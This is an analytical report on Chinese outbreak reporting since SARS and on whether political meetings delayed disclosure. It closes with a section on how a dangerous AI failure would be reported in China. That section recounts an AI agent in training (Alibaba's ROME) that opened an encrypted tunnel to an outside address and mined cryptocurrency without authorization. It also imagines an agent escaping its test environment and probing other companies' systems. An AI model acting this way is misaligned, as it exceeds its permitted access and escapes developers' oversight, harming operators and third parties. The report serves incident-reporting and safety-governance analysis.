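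The authorities must now investigate complaints that officials are breaking the infectious disease law, keep the complainant's identity confidential and pay a reward if the complaint proves correct. The 2004 law gave people the right to complain, but the article granting that right promised neither confidentiality nor a reward. A doctor who knew that her hospital was hiding cases could now use this procedure, though the first office to receive her complaint might be part of the local government that wanted them hidden.

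### More signals, and more people to send them

Since 2023 the authorities have also tried to detect outbreaks without waiting for a doctor to enter a case. In August 2024 the disease control administration and other ministries called for a "multi-trigger" system, in which any of several kinds of evidence can set off an alert. That year the administration also told local health authorities to give priority to clusters of unexplained pneumonia in their emergency drills. That scenario is closer to what happened in Wuhan than the July 2019 exercise, which simulated a virus arriving from abroad.

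The surveillance rules of 28 December 2025 made this approach a routine duty. Under them, provinces must submit their monitoring plans to the national administration for approval. According to Yang, hospitals must track fever clinic visits and groups of symptoms as well as diagnosed diseases, and must quickly report anything abnormal to the local CDC. Other data cover animals, the environment, public opinion and online medicine sales. The emergency law adds a network of monitoring points that includes schools, pharmacies, food markets and sewage plants.

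These sources make an outbreak harder to hide, because an official can more easily persuade three hospitals to delay their reports than change how many people buy fever medicine. But a rise in sales could also mean ordinary flu, and local CDCs are still the first to decide whether to investigate.

Reports from the public had been a weak point. A national survey in early 2025, *2025年我国传染病疫情公众线索感知工作情况调查分析*, covered 3,259 CDCs and found seven main reporting channels under four kinds of agency. Telephone lines were the most widespread, but most CDC lines received no outbreak tips from the public in an average month of 2024. Almost 93 percent of the CDCs' disease inquiry lines recorded calls on paper, and only about 10 percent of CDCs planned to connect these lines to their province's warning platform.

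In November 2025 the disease control administration told provinces to build or improve hotlines, websites and WeChat services for such tips. It specified which signals to ask for, how to check them and how to protect callers' data. A separate trial measure in February 2026 created rewards for the first people and institutions to report a major outbreak. This is the latest change recorded in Yang's April 2026 paper.

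Rewards make sense because a doctor who raises an alarm bears most of the risk and gets little of the benefit. They may work best for doctors who are unsure whether a report is worth the trouble. A doctor who expects her director to punish her will probably care more about keeping her job than about a payment, especially one she would get only after officials agreed that she was right.

### Three tests before the new laws

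The reporting of COVID-19 deaths in the winter of 2022–23 was the most serious of these tests, and China did badly. By then it had the Biosecurity Law and the new disease control administration, but the 2004 infectious disease law was still in force. After ending zero-COVID in December 2022, officials counted as COVID-19 deaths only those from pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus. They reported a few dozen deaths over several weeks while hospitals and crematoriums were overwhelmed. In early January, WHO said publicly that the figures understated the epidemic's impact.

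On 14 January 2023 the health ministry announced 59,938 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January. It attributed 5,503 of them to respiratory failure caused by the virus and the rest to the virus combined with other illnesses. The new total still left out people who died at home, and several outside estimates of excess deaths that winter exceeded one million.

The definition of a COVID-19 death excluded about nine-tenths of the hospital deaths the ministry later announced, which made the official count a poor guide for the public. Separating people who died of the virus from those who died with it is difficult, and countries have done it differently. But as in Wuhan in January 2020, a narrow definition kept the official count low. Faster reporting from hospitals would not have helped, because the national authorities chose the definition. The 2025 law requires accurate death figures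 but lets the national administration write the detailed rules, so it could permit the same choice.

China responded better in November 2023, when children with pneumonia crowded northern hospitals. The health ministry had described a rise in respiratory illness at a press conference on 13 November. After reports of undiagnosed clusters appeared, WHO formally asked for more data on 22 November, and Chinese officials provided information and joined a call with it the next day. They attributed the illnesses to known causes, including influenza and a common bacterium, and said they had found no new pathogen. In January 2020, China had taken two days to answer WHO's formal request.

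The draft infectious disease law had received only its first review by then, so it cannot explain the improvement. The new administration and the memory of Wuhan may have helped. But it was also easier for officials to be open, because they could give a reassuring answer that seems to have been true.

In July 2025 an outbreak of chikungunya, a painful but rarely fatal disease spread by mosquitoes, began in Foshan, the city in Guangdong where the first known SARS patient had fallen ill. Local authorities were publishing case counts by mid-July, and the total soon reached several thousand. The revised law had passed but was not yet in force, and the trial rules on warnings came out while the outbreak was spreading. Officials in Foshan were thus able to publicize an outbreak of a disease that the revised law does not name.

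They had less reason to hide it than Wuhan's officials had in 2020. Doctors already knew the virus, few patients were in danger, and the authorities needed residents to empty the standing water where mosquitoes breed. National experts kept discussing the risk openly after the new laws took effect. The China CDC's *2025年11月中国需关注的突发公共卫生事件风险评估* (2025) warned that the risk of local spread remained relatively high in Guangdong and other southern areas.

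### Yang's verdict

Yang gives "a qualified yes" when asked whether China will handle the next new disease better than it handled the Wuhan outbreak, assuming the pathogen is about as hard to contain as the COVID-19 virus. He expects warning signs to get out of a single hospital or city more easily because more channels can carry them. Officials also have legal authority to act before they know the cause, and the emergency law gives them clearer duties to report upward and start a coordinated response.

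Yang's reservations are about the first days of an outbreak. The reforms have strengthened the party-state's ability to act but have not given health experts autonomy. Both the disease control administration and the new laws operate under party leadership, and local leaders still have careers to protect. Yang therefore expects the greatest improvement in the middle and later stages, once the leadership has decided that a disease is dangerous. He thinks the deciding factor early on may be whether leaders at several levels are willing to hear bad news and protect the professionals who report it.

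This judgment fits the evidence, although reporting in the first days of an outbreak may also improve somewhat. Wuhan's officials kept cases out of one reporting system for about a week. Officials who tried this now would be breaking an explicit ban, and laboratories in other cities, medicine sales or callers hoping for a reward could still reveal the outbreak. There is less reason to expect more honest public information, because national authorities published misleading figures in the winter of 2022–23 about a disease they already knew well.

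## Did the meetings cause the delays?

A political meeting caused a delay if officials would have disclosed the outbreak sooner had the meeting been held in another month. It amplified the delay if officials already had reasons to keep quiet and the meeting led them to disclose less or wait longer. If they would have behaved the same way without it, the overlap was a coincidence. The strongest evidence of a cause is an order that mentions the meeting, followed by testimony from people who took part. Most of the evidence from January 2020 consists of matching dates, which are the weakest kind.

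### The reasons officials gave

The only order that mentions a meeting comes from Beijing in 2003. It banned publicizing SARS, and Jiang Yanyong described it secondhand. His statement said the purpose was stability, but TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) also summarized the order, reporting that officials told medical staff in army hospitals to say nothing "lest it interfere with" the NPC. A second physician confirmed that version, so two doctors linked the silence to the meeting itself, not just to stability.

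Three later accounts rely on Jiang and should count with his statement as one source. Huang's chapter for the Institute of Medicine and the ChinaFile article both take the hospital order from him. The recollection carried by Michigan Public, written by the reporter who received his letter, describes the same five-paragraph statement. The Los Angeles Times separately reported a ban on media coverage during the session, but named no source for it. The ban was probably related to the session because it covered the same period, though the newspaper did not say so.

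Fewsmith gives a slightly different explanation. He attributes the failure to report SARS to a wish for stability during the leadership handover and to a bureaucratic habit of secrecy, even inside the government. He adds that the handover left it unclear who was in charge. The handover ended at the NPC session, so the dates cannot show whether the handover or the meeting mattered more. If the handover did, an ordinary annual session would be less likely to delay disclosure than the 2003 session was.

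The evidence from Wuhan is weaker. Lv and colleagues argue that the local two sessions gave leaders a reason to hide the outbreak, but they cite no order that mentions the sessions. They infer the motive from the dates and from how superiors judge local leaders. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital described how an instruction to report cautiously turned into "trying not to report at all", but their testimony doesn't explain the reason for the pressure. According to Good Authority, reprimanded doctors were told that they had caused panic and "disrupted Wuhan's development and stability", which local leaders care about all year. The national health minister's memo of 14 January didn't give the coming NPC as a reason for secrecy either.

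### When the silence began and ended

If meetings caused the silence, officials should have disclosed less as a meeting approached and more once it closed. Guangdong's officials did not follow this pattern in early 2003. They disclosed the disease at press conferences on 11 February, 22 days before the NPC opened, and the blackout began on 23 February, after newspapers had started to criticize them. The approaching NPC may have made them less tolerant of criticism.

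Officials in Beijing went on hiding the city's SARS cases for 33 days after the 14-day NPC session closed. Preparing for the session may have distracted top leaders in early March, but they didn't hold their first cabinet meeting on the disease until 15 days after the session ended.

A meeting could still have caused a silence that continued after it ended. Officials who had hidden cases from the NPC would have had to explain themselves if they published the true figures a week later, so they may have stayed silent to protect themselves. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it would fit a silence of any length.

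In Wuhan, the suppression started before the meetings. By 5 January 2020, officials had kept cases out of the direct reporting system, hospital managers had silenced doctors, and the police had reprimanded Li Wenliang. The timing of the city's bulletins fits the meetings much more closely. The health commission issued bulletins on 31 December, 3 January and 5 January, stopped for exactly the five days of the city's two sessions, and resumed the next day.

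A five-day gap could begin on any of 17 dates in the 21 days from 31 December to 20 January, so a randomly timed gap would have a roughly 6 percent chance of matching the city's sessions exactly. That figure probably overstates the evidence for a link, since nobody predicted the gap beforehand and an observer could have found other patterns just as striking. The change in how the commission counted cases and the lack of test kits until around 10 January could also explain the gap.

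The bulletins also resumed on the day the provincial sessions opened in the same city. Anyone who attributes the delays to the meetings has to explain why the city sessions led to no bulletins at all, while the provincial sessions led to bulletins that reported no new cases. Perhaps officials thought that once the virus had killed someone, publishing a reassuring number was safer than staying silent. The bulletins next reported new cases within an hour of the end of the day the provincial sessions closed, but experts had confirmed those cases only the day before the sessions closed, using newly arrived test kits.

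### Explanations that do not need a meeting

Secrecy rules applied all year, so they cannot explain why Guangdong's officials disclosed the disease in February and then stopped, or why Wuhan's bulletins ceased on 6 January. Yang Fengchun, a Beijing University professor, told the Los Angeles Times that the government had a tradition of withholding information, but a constant tradition cannot explain the timing either.

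Scientific uncertainty and the shortage of tests explain a low case count better than they explain an order to keep quiet. They account fairly well for what happened in Wuhan in the first half of January 2020, because doctors could not confirm a case without a test. But they are a poor explanation for Beijing in March 2003, since the ministry reportedly knew that the city had cases.

Officials may also have kept quiet to protect the Lunar New Year holiday. In 2003 it fell on 1 February, more than a month before the NPC opened, so it could have encouraged silence in Guangdong but not in Beijing. In 2020 it fell on 25 January, eight days after Hubei's sessions closed, which makes it almost impossible to tell whether officials were protecting the holiday or the meetings. Lv and colleagues note that Wuhan's tourism office launched holiday events and gave out free tickets to attractions, and that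 Hubei's top leaders attended a holiday gala. They attribute the Baibuting banquet to the same concern for stability as the missing case reports, because the neighborhood had held a national "model community" award since 2001 and used the banquet to show itself off. But the banquet took place the day after the provincial sessions ended, so the officials who allowed it were not protecting a meeting then in progress.

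Worry about the economy also lasts all year. Huang argues that Chinese leaders believe growth will solve the country's problems and depends on stability, and that officials anywhere would find it hard to balance these aims against public health. In his account, the NPC added to a concern that officials already had, because admitting to an epidemic just as a new government took office could also have damaged the party's image.

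Lv and colleagues also consider whether local officials were hiding a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They think not, because the institute belongs to the central government, so local leaders had neither a motive nor the authority to cover up for it. Local officials also closed the seafood market and required a link to it before confirming a case, which suggests they believed the market was the source.

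### How surprising is an overlap?

China has so many political meetings and sensitive dates that an outbreak may overlap with one by chance. Suppose officials delay disclosure for *L* days, starting on a random day of the year. The delay overlaps with a meeting of *b* days if it starts on any of *b* + *L* − 1 days. For *n* sensitive periods that total *B* days and lie at least *L* − 1 days apart, the chance of an overlap with at least one is:

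(*B* + *n*(*L* − 1)) / 365

The table uses a delay of 21 days, the time from Wuhan's first bulletin to the public warning of 20 January. It counts the local sessions as one period, based on Wuhan in 2020, where the city's session lasted five days and the province's seven-day session followed immediately. The national session lasts 14 days from 5 March, as in 2003. The other entries are assumptions: one four-day party plenum (a meeting of the full Central Committee) and five anniversaries, such as 4 June, with three sensitive days each. The totals would be higher in a year with a party congress.

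| Sensitive periods included | Days | Share of the year | Chance that a 21-day delay overlaps with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, provincial and national sessions | 26 | 7% | 18% |
| The sessions and a plenum | 30 | 8% | 25% |
| The sessions, a plenum and five anniversaries | 45 | 12% | 56% |
| All of these, plus two weeks of preparation before the local and the national sessions | 73 | 20% | 64% |

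The answer therefore depends heavily on which dates count as sensitive. Someone who looks for any notable date near an outbreak will find one more often than not. An overlap with the two sessions alone has an 18 percent chance of occurring, so it looks more meaningful.

But that figure assumes that outbreaks are equally likely to begin in any month, whereas SARS and COVID-19 were both respiratory diseases that spread in winter. If the delay starts on a random day between 1 December and 28 February, it overlaps with the local or national sessions for 48 of the 90 possible start dates, or 53 percent. An overlap is even weaker evidence when the delay is longer. Beijing's correction of 20 April 2003 came 90 days after the ministry's experts reached Guangzhou, and a delay of that length starting in winter would always overlap with at least one of the sessions.

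If the timing were a coincidence, there would then be about a 53 percent chance of finding an overlap in both outbreaks. The overlap therefore multiplies the odds of the meeting explanation over coincidence by at most 1.9 (1 divided by 0.53). A reader who initially gave the meeting explanation a 25 percent chance would raise that to about 38 percent at most, and would still need better evidence.

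The choice of cases also biases the comparison. SARS and COVID-19 became famous because they spread widely, but an outbreak that officials disclosed promptly during a session week might attract little notice. A fair test would compare reporting times inside and outside session weeks for every outbreak over several decades.

### Coal mines and provincial meetings

Coal-mine accidents are frequent enough for a statistical test of this kind. *The impact of political cycle* (Nie, Jiang and Wang, 2013) uses monthly data for China's provinces from 2000 to 2010 to compare accidents and casualties during the provincial two sessions with those at other times. It controls for other effects of time, which should remove at least some of the ordinary seasonal pattern.

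Accidents and casualties fell significantly during the sessions, although the paper's abstract gives no figure for the drop. Accidents fell more in provinces with more media exposure and in those where the vice governor responsible for safety might soon get another term. The link to another term supports the idea that officials act on career worries at meeting time.

Official accident figures omit disasters that mine owners and local officials conceal, so a fall in the figures could mean fewer accidents or fewer reports. Nie and colleagues conclude that officials seem to have reduced accidents by limiting production, not by making mines safer. If so, most of the drop was probably real, because idle mines have few fatal accidents. The media result fits this, since concealment should be harder where journalists are more active. But owners and officials may still have concealed some accidents.

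The study is therefore good evidence that provincial meetings change how officials behave, but only weak evidence that they make officials hide things. It may still help explain the delayed disclosure in Wuhan. A governor who wants to avoid accidents during a meeting can close a mine until the meeting ends, but he can't suspend an outbreak. The quickest way for him to reduce the number of reported infections is to stop looking for them or to stop publishing what he finds.

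### Bad news on the stock market

Share prices can show whether companies are hiding bad news before a political event or simply have less of it. If they are hiding it, their shares should fall sharply when the news comes out after the event. Nothing unusual should happen afterwards if they simply had fewer problems.

In *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (2015), Piotroski, Wong and Zhang found the second pattern among Chinese listed companies between 1993 and 2011. Share price crashes became less common before the party's national congresses and the promotions of senior provincial politicians, and more common after them. The effect was strongest in the three months before an event, among companies with close political ties, and in provinces dominated by factions and cronyism. Newspapers also published fewer articles about the affected companies before these events.

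The result could have been different. Piotroski and colleagues note that investors could have treated silence before a congress as bad news, which would have removed the benefit of hiding anything, and that rivals could have leaked the information. For this report, the study's main limitation is that it did not cover the two sessions. Only three party congresses met in the years it studied, although there were many more promotions.

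Deng, Jiang and Young (2017), in *Short Selling and Politically Motivated Negative Information Hoarding*, a working paper, extended the method to the national two sessions and covered 2002 to 2014. They first removed the part of each company's daily return that movements in the whole market could explain. They then divided the remaining returns into days above and below the company's average, and calculated:

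DUVOL = log [ (*n*ᵤ − 1) × *D* / ((*n*_d − 1) × *U*) ]

*D* is the sum of the squared returns on down days, and *n*_d is the number of those days. *U* and *n*ᵤ are the same quantities for up days. A high value means that the share price falls more sharply than it rises. The measure of hidden news is the value for the three months after a meeting minus the value for the meeting and the three months before it.

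From 2010, regulators let investors bet against a growing list of companies by short selling, which rewards people for discovering bad news. Deng and colleagues compared companies on the list with similar ones that were not, before and after the change. Once on the list, companies hid less bad news around meetings. The reduction was larger for state-owned, larger and less transparent companies, and larger around party congresses than around the two sessions.

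The two sessions always fall in March in these data, and Chinese companies must publish their annual reports by the end of April, so the months after a session would contain more bad news even if nobody had hidden any. Comparing listed companies with similar ones reduces this problem when measuring the effect of short selling, but not when measuring the effect of the sessions themselves. The evidence that officials and companies suppress bad news is therefore stronger for party congresses and promotions than for annual sessions like those held in Wuhan.

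### What ended each delay

None of the delays ended simply because a meeting closed.

| Delay | What put pressure on officials | How disclosure came | Nearest two sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong, to 11 February 2003 | Text messages and panic buying | Provincial press conferences | NPC opened 22 days later |
| Beijing, to 20 April 2003 | Jiang's letter, WHO's public doubts and foreign travel warnings | A new count ordered from the top | NPC had closed 33 days earlier |
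| Wuhan, to 31 December 2019 | Leaked notices and press reports | The city's first bulletin | City sessions opened 6 days later |
| Wuhan, to 20 January 2020 | The case in Thailand and a visit by senior experts | Zhong Nanshan's broadcast and Xi's instruction | Provincial sessions had closed 3 days earlier |

Jiang's letter, which usually gets most of the credit for ending the delay in Beijing, probably brought forward a decision that the leaders would have had to make anyway. Pressure was already building. By Fewsmith's account, on 7 April, the day before TIME published, Premier Wen Jiabao complained about the army's failure to report. According to Huang, 40.9 percent of urban residents had also heard about the disease through unofficial channels while public discussion was banned. The letter was still important, because an earlier correction prevented infections. Asia Society's *My Meeting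 With Jiang Yanyong* also credits it with making room for other doctors and officials to tell the truth, and with leading to the removal of the health minister and the mayor.

The case in Thailand led national officials to change what they told one another about the Wuhan outbreak, but they did not change their public statements until Zhong's team visited the city. Good Authority argues that China CDC experts would probably have recognized the danger sooner if they had seen the local report of 30 December describing an infected family, or had talked to infectious disease doctors at the main hospitals. If so, the obstacle was local control of information, which had begun before the meetings.

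Both times, top leaders had to intervene to get an honest count. In January 2020 they acted about six weeks before the NPC was due to open, then postponed the session to May. An upcoming national meeting did not prevent disclosure once the leaders had decided the disease was serious.

### Cause, amplifier or coincidence

Beijing in March 2003 is the only case in which a meeting was probably a cause of delay, and only of the silence during the session. Over the next month, the NPC at most made the delay worse, because it left officials with false figures to defend.

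Guangdong's silence in January and early February 2003 seems to have coincided with the political meetings by chance. A new provincial government took office on 20 January, but nobody has connected that to the silence, and the secrecy rules, the holiday and the economy are enough to explain it. The meetings' role in the blackout of 23 February is less clear. Criticism in the press was the immediate trigger, but the approaching NPC may have made the reaction stronger.

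Wuhan's local sessions probably made the delay worse from 6 to 17 January 2020. Officials had begun to suppress information earlier, and a strict case definition and a shortage of tests would have kept the count low even without the meetings. But the gap in the bulletins closely matches the dates of the city's sessions, and the studies of mines and share prices make it more believable that officials would react to a meeting in this way. The sessions are a weaker explanation for the national health ministry's delays, because the ministry had no stake in how they went. For H7N9 in 2013, coincidence is still the better assumption.

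Without its January sessions, Wuhan would probably still have reprimanded Li and missed most of its infections. But it might have published some figures between 6 and 10 January, and delegates would not have gathered there the following week, while the city was reporting no new cases.

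## How a dangerous AI failure would be reported in China

China has reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents, illegal content and public emergencies, but none of them makes loss of control over an AI system reportable in itself. A Chinese company may have only four hours to tell the authorities if its AI system damages a computer network, but it may not have to tell anyone if the system escapes its developers' control inside a laboratory and causes no damage.

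Some senior Chinese experts want to change this. According to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, called for mandatory incident reporting at a Hong Kong forum in late 2026. China still had no comprehensive AI law at the time, though Beijing had confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

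### The cybersecurity deadlines

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, sets the strictest deadlines in its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The measures add detail to duties already in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

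The regulator, in its published answers to journalists, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause may be a person, an attack, a vulnerability, a fault in software or hardware, or a natural disaster. A break-in to a company's server by an AI agent would probably qualify, whether officials regarded the agent as an attacker or as faulty software. The duty to report applies to anyone in China who builds or runs a network or provides services through one, which includes practically every AI developer.

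The deadline depends on the type of operator.

| Operator | First report | Deadline | Next step in the most serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | The department that protects that infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | National authorities, within 30 minutes |
| Central party or government body | Its own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | The national regulator, within 1 hour |
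| Any other operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The national regulator, within 1 hour |

Most private AI developers probably belong in the last row, although a large cloud provider might count as critical infrastructure. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that operators must also tell the police if they suspect a crime. The 30-minute deadline, which looks the most demanding, applies to the authorities, not the company.

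The reporting period starts when the operator discovers the incident or learns of it, according to Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*. A company that hires a contractor to run its security still has to report incidents, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). The measures provide for heavier punishment if a late, false or concealed report leads to serious harm, and for leniency towards operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

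Lawyers disagree about how serious an incident must be before the deadlines apply. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) applies them only to the top three of four severity levels. An incident qualifies if, for example, it disrupts water, electricity, transport or medical care for more than 100,000 people, causes losses of 5 million yuan, or involves a leak of important data that seriously threatens national security and social stability. Conventus Law also excludes the lowest level. But Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* concludes that operators must report every incident within the deadlines.

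This disagreement matters more for AI laboratories than for most companies. A laboratory's first dangerous failure might affect one server and alarm a few engineers, which would put it at the lowest level. Under the narrower reading, the laboratory could keep it private.

### A failure that has harmed nobody

Even the broader reading requires harm. Suppose an agent escapes the isolated environment where developers are testing it, and an engineer shuts it down before it affects anything else. The developers have learned that their safeguards don't work and that the model will get past them. But no network has failed and no data has leaked, so they could reasonably argue that no incident took place.

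They would have a weaker argument if the agent had changed files on the company's own servers. The definition doesn't exclude damage to the operator's own systems, although the company could still deny any effect on the wider economy or society. If the agent had copied its model to an outside computer, the duty to report might depend on whether the authorities had classified the model as important data. The duty would be clearest if the agent had broken into another company's system. That company would also be a network operator with its own duty to report, but it might report an ordinary hacking attack without knowing that an AI system was responsible.

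Chinese experts have suggested criteria that would fit such failures better. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, opposes a general slowdown in AI development, but he told the Hong Kong forum that restrictions should target systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. A reporting rule based on these criteria would cover an escape that harmed nobody. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a good reason to require a report afterwards.

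### Rules written with AI in mind

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to stop illegal content, correct the model that produced it and report the matter to the authorities. Providers must also report people who use the service for illegal activities. The measures call for prompt action but set no deadline in hours. More importantly, they exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore usually don't cover a model still in training, even if it is the developer's most capable.

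The legislature passed an amended Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to the Japan External Trade Organization (2026). The amendments added an article on AI that supports research and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are tasks for the state, and the article does not create a separate category of AI incident that companies must report. An older duty may be more useful. Anyone who provides a network product or service and finds a security defect in it must fix it, tell users and inform the authorities. That could cover a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale, but it fits an internal prototype poorly.

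The national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI among the risks that governments should prepare for, alongside familiar risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks. It sets out what officials should do once they know about an emergency. Like China's emergency law, it relies on local governments to manage the first response, so they keep the authority over their territory that shaped reporting from Guangdong and Wuhan.

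Of the documents discussed here, only the AI Safety Governance Framework clearly describes the possibility that AI systems could escape human control. A national standards committee published it in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It recommends ways for developers to manage such risks, but it is guidance, so ignoring it would not in itself break the law, and it can't compel anyone to report the danger.

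### Secrecy and employees

Under Chinese law, government departments at provincial level or above are responsible for warning the public about cybersecurity risks. Companies may have to notify their own users of a defect, but anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities or intrusions must follow state rules. A developer can describe its own failure in public if the information is not secret and no other rule forbids it, but it has little legal reason to do so and good commercial reasons not to.

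Secrecy would be a greater obstacle to reporting in a state laboratory or a national project. China's state secrets law covers science and technology, and networks that handle state secrets must follow secrecy rules as well as the Cybersecurity Law. The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for military networks. The civilian regulator might therefore never learn of a failure in an army AI project, just as the health ministry lacked SARS figures from Beijing's army hospitals in 2003.

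Employees have some protection if they go to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the receiving agency to keep the person's identity confidential. In September 2019 the State Council also called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks, but this was an instruction to regulators and did not give employees detailed rights against their employers.

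An engineer worried about an escaped AI agent would also have to decide whether anyone had done anything reportable. If she reported an agent that had harmed no network, her manager could accuse her of disclosing trade secrets over a technical problem. Telling former classmates or posting the logs online would be riskier, because confidentiality protections cover only reports to an agency. Doctors have a similar gap in protection under the 2025 disease laws.

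### What Chinese developers have disclosed

The best-known incident comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its researchers on training a model called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers early one morning. The researchers checked the logs and found that ROME itself had started the tool calls and run the code that led to this network activity.

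The researchers were training the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and receives rewards for successful ones. In the case they found most striking, the agent opened an encrypted tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside address. Firewalls often block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, so a tunnel opened from the inside can give an outsider a way in. The agent also diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency. The researchers concluded that such agents can spontaneously take hazardous actions that nobody authorized.

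The paper is strong evidence that a Chinese laboratory has already had a failure of this kind, because the developers had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing one. But outsiders can't check the logs, and the word "spontaneously" describes only where the behavior came from, which leaves open what the agent was trying to achieve. Network security caught the problem, which suggests that the people watching the training run would otherwise have missed it, at least for a while.

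Whether Alibaba had to report the incident is less clear. The measures on cybersecurity incidents took effect only in November 2025, and the researchers date the alarm only to "early one morning", so it may have come before then. They wrote that the mining raised costs and created clear legal and reputational exposure, but they describe no leak of important data or disruption to the public. A similar event today would probably not have to be reported within four hours under Morgan Lewis' reading, but it might under Latham & Watkins' reading if the authorities counted wasted computing power and a weakness in the company's defenses as harm.

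The researchers published their account in a technical paper on training methods, to help explain why agents need to stay within limits that people set. The account was useful to other researchers, but it could not replace an incident notice, because a regulator or a rival laboratory with the same weakness would have needed the information within days.

Chinese developers publish safety tests more readily than they report incidents. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation with the paper on its R1 model that *Nature* published in September 2025. Two months earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, had published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as deception and self-replication. Xiao Qian, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua University, wrote in a September 2026 article that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading developer, had recently begun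 to speak publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But a developer can choose which tests to publish and when, while an incident may happen at a very bad time for the company.

### A safety association without powers

Such reports could go to the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members have the expertise to understand a report like Alibaba's and regularly meet foreign researchers. The association began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

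However, the association is not a regulator, so it can't order a company to hand over its logs, punish concealment or announce an emergency. Its position resembles that of the China CDC in 2019 but is weaker, because hospitals had a legal duty to report cases.

It could become more important if Beijing and Washington start to exchange warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the exchange would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

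### The channel to Washington

The United States and China first tried to set up a channel for AI emergencies in 2024, when they held talks in Switzerland. But in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), American participants said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned to American export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The idea of an emergency channel returned in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

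President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create the bilateral channel for incidents at their Washington summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, except that the White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council wrote of AI. Both governments promised the channel and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council said in November.

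Neither statement defined "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a market crash or an intrusion that used AI, and asked who would answer at each end. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Only Triolo's version would cover an escaped agent that got into foreign computers without damaging them.

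Triolo also said that each government first needs domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington could ask Beijing about an event that no Chinese official had heard of. Gong similarly wanted the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones companies had to report.

The first round of the dialogue took place in New York in September. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry, quoted by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, said Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led it as part of their trade consultations. This gives the talks senior leadership and a regular schedule, but it could also expose them to trade disputes unrelated to safety.

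It is unclear whether the second exchange took place on time. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, around the annual summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). Before Washington had published its account of the meeting, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this promise.

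United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue. In early December the Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, said that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit. A meeting could still have taken place on the 27th, more than a week after the summit, but neither government seems to have announced one. There is also no public evidence that the channel has started to operate.

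### An escape one week before the NPC

Suppose a private developer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, is training an AI agent shortly before the National People's Congress opens on 5 March. At 2 a.m. on 26 February a firewall flags unusual traffic, and by 5 a.m. the engineers have established that the agent left its test environment, connected to an outside server and probed the systems of several other companies. They stop the training run. As far as they can tell, the agent has damaged nothing.

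The table assumes that the company counts as an ordinary network operator.

| Time | Who could learn of it | Duty to tell them | Where the news could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | Engineers on duty | The company's own procedures | They treat the alarm as a configuration error |
| 5 a.m. | Senior managers | The company's own procedures | They decide that nothing was harmed, or that the incident is too minor to report |
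| 6 to 9 a.m. | Zhejiang's cyberspace office | Four hours after the company learns of a reportable incident | The office accepts the company's view that the matter is minor |
| Within the next hour | The national regulator | One hour, but only in the most serious cases | The province keeps the report |
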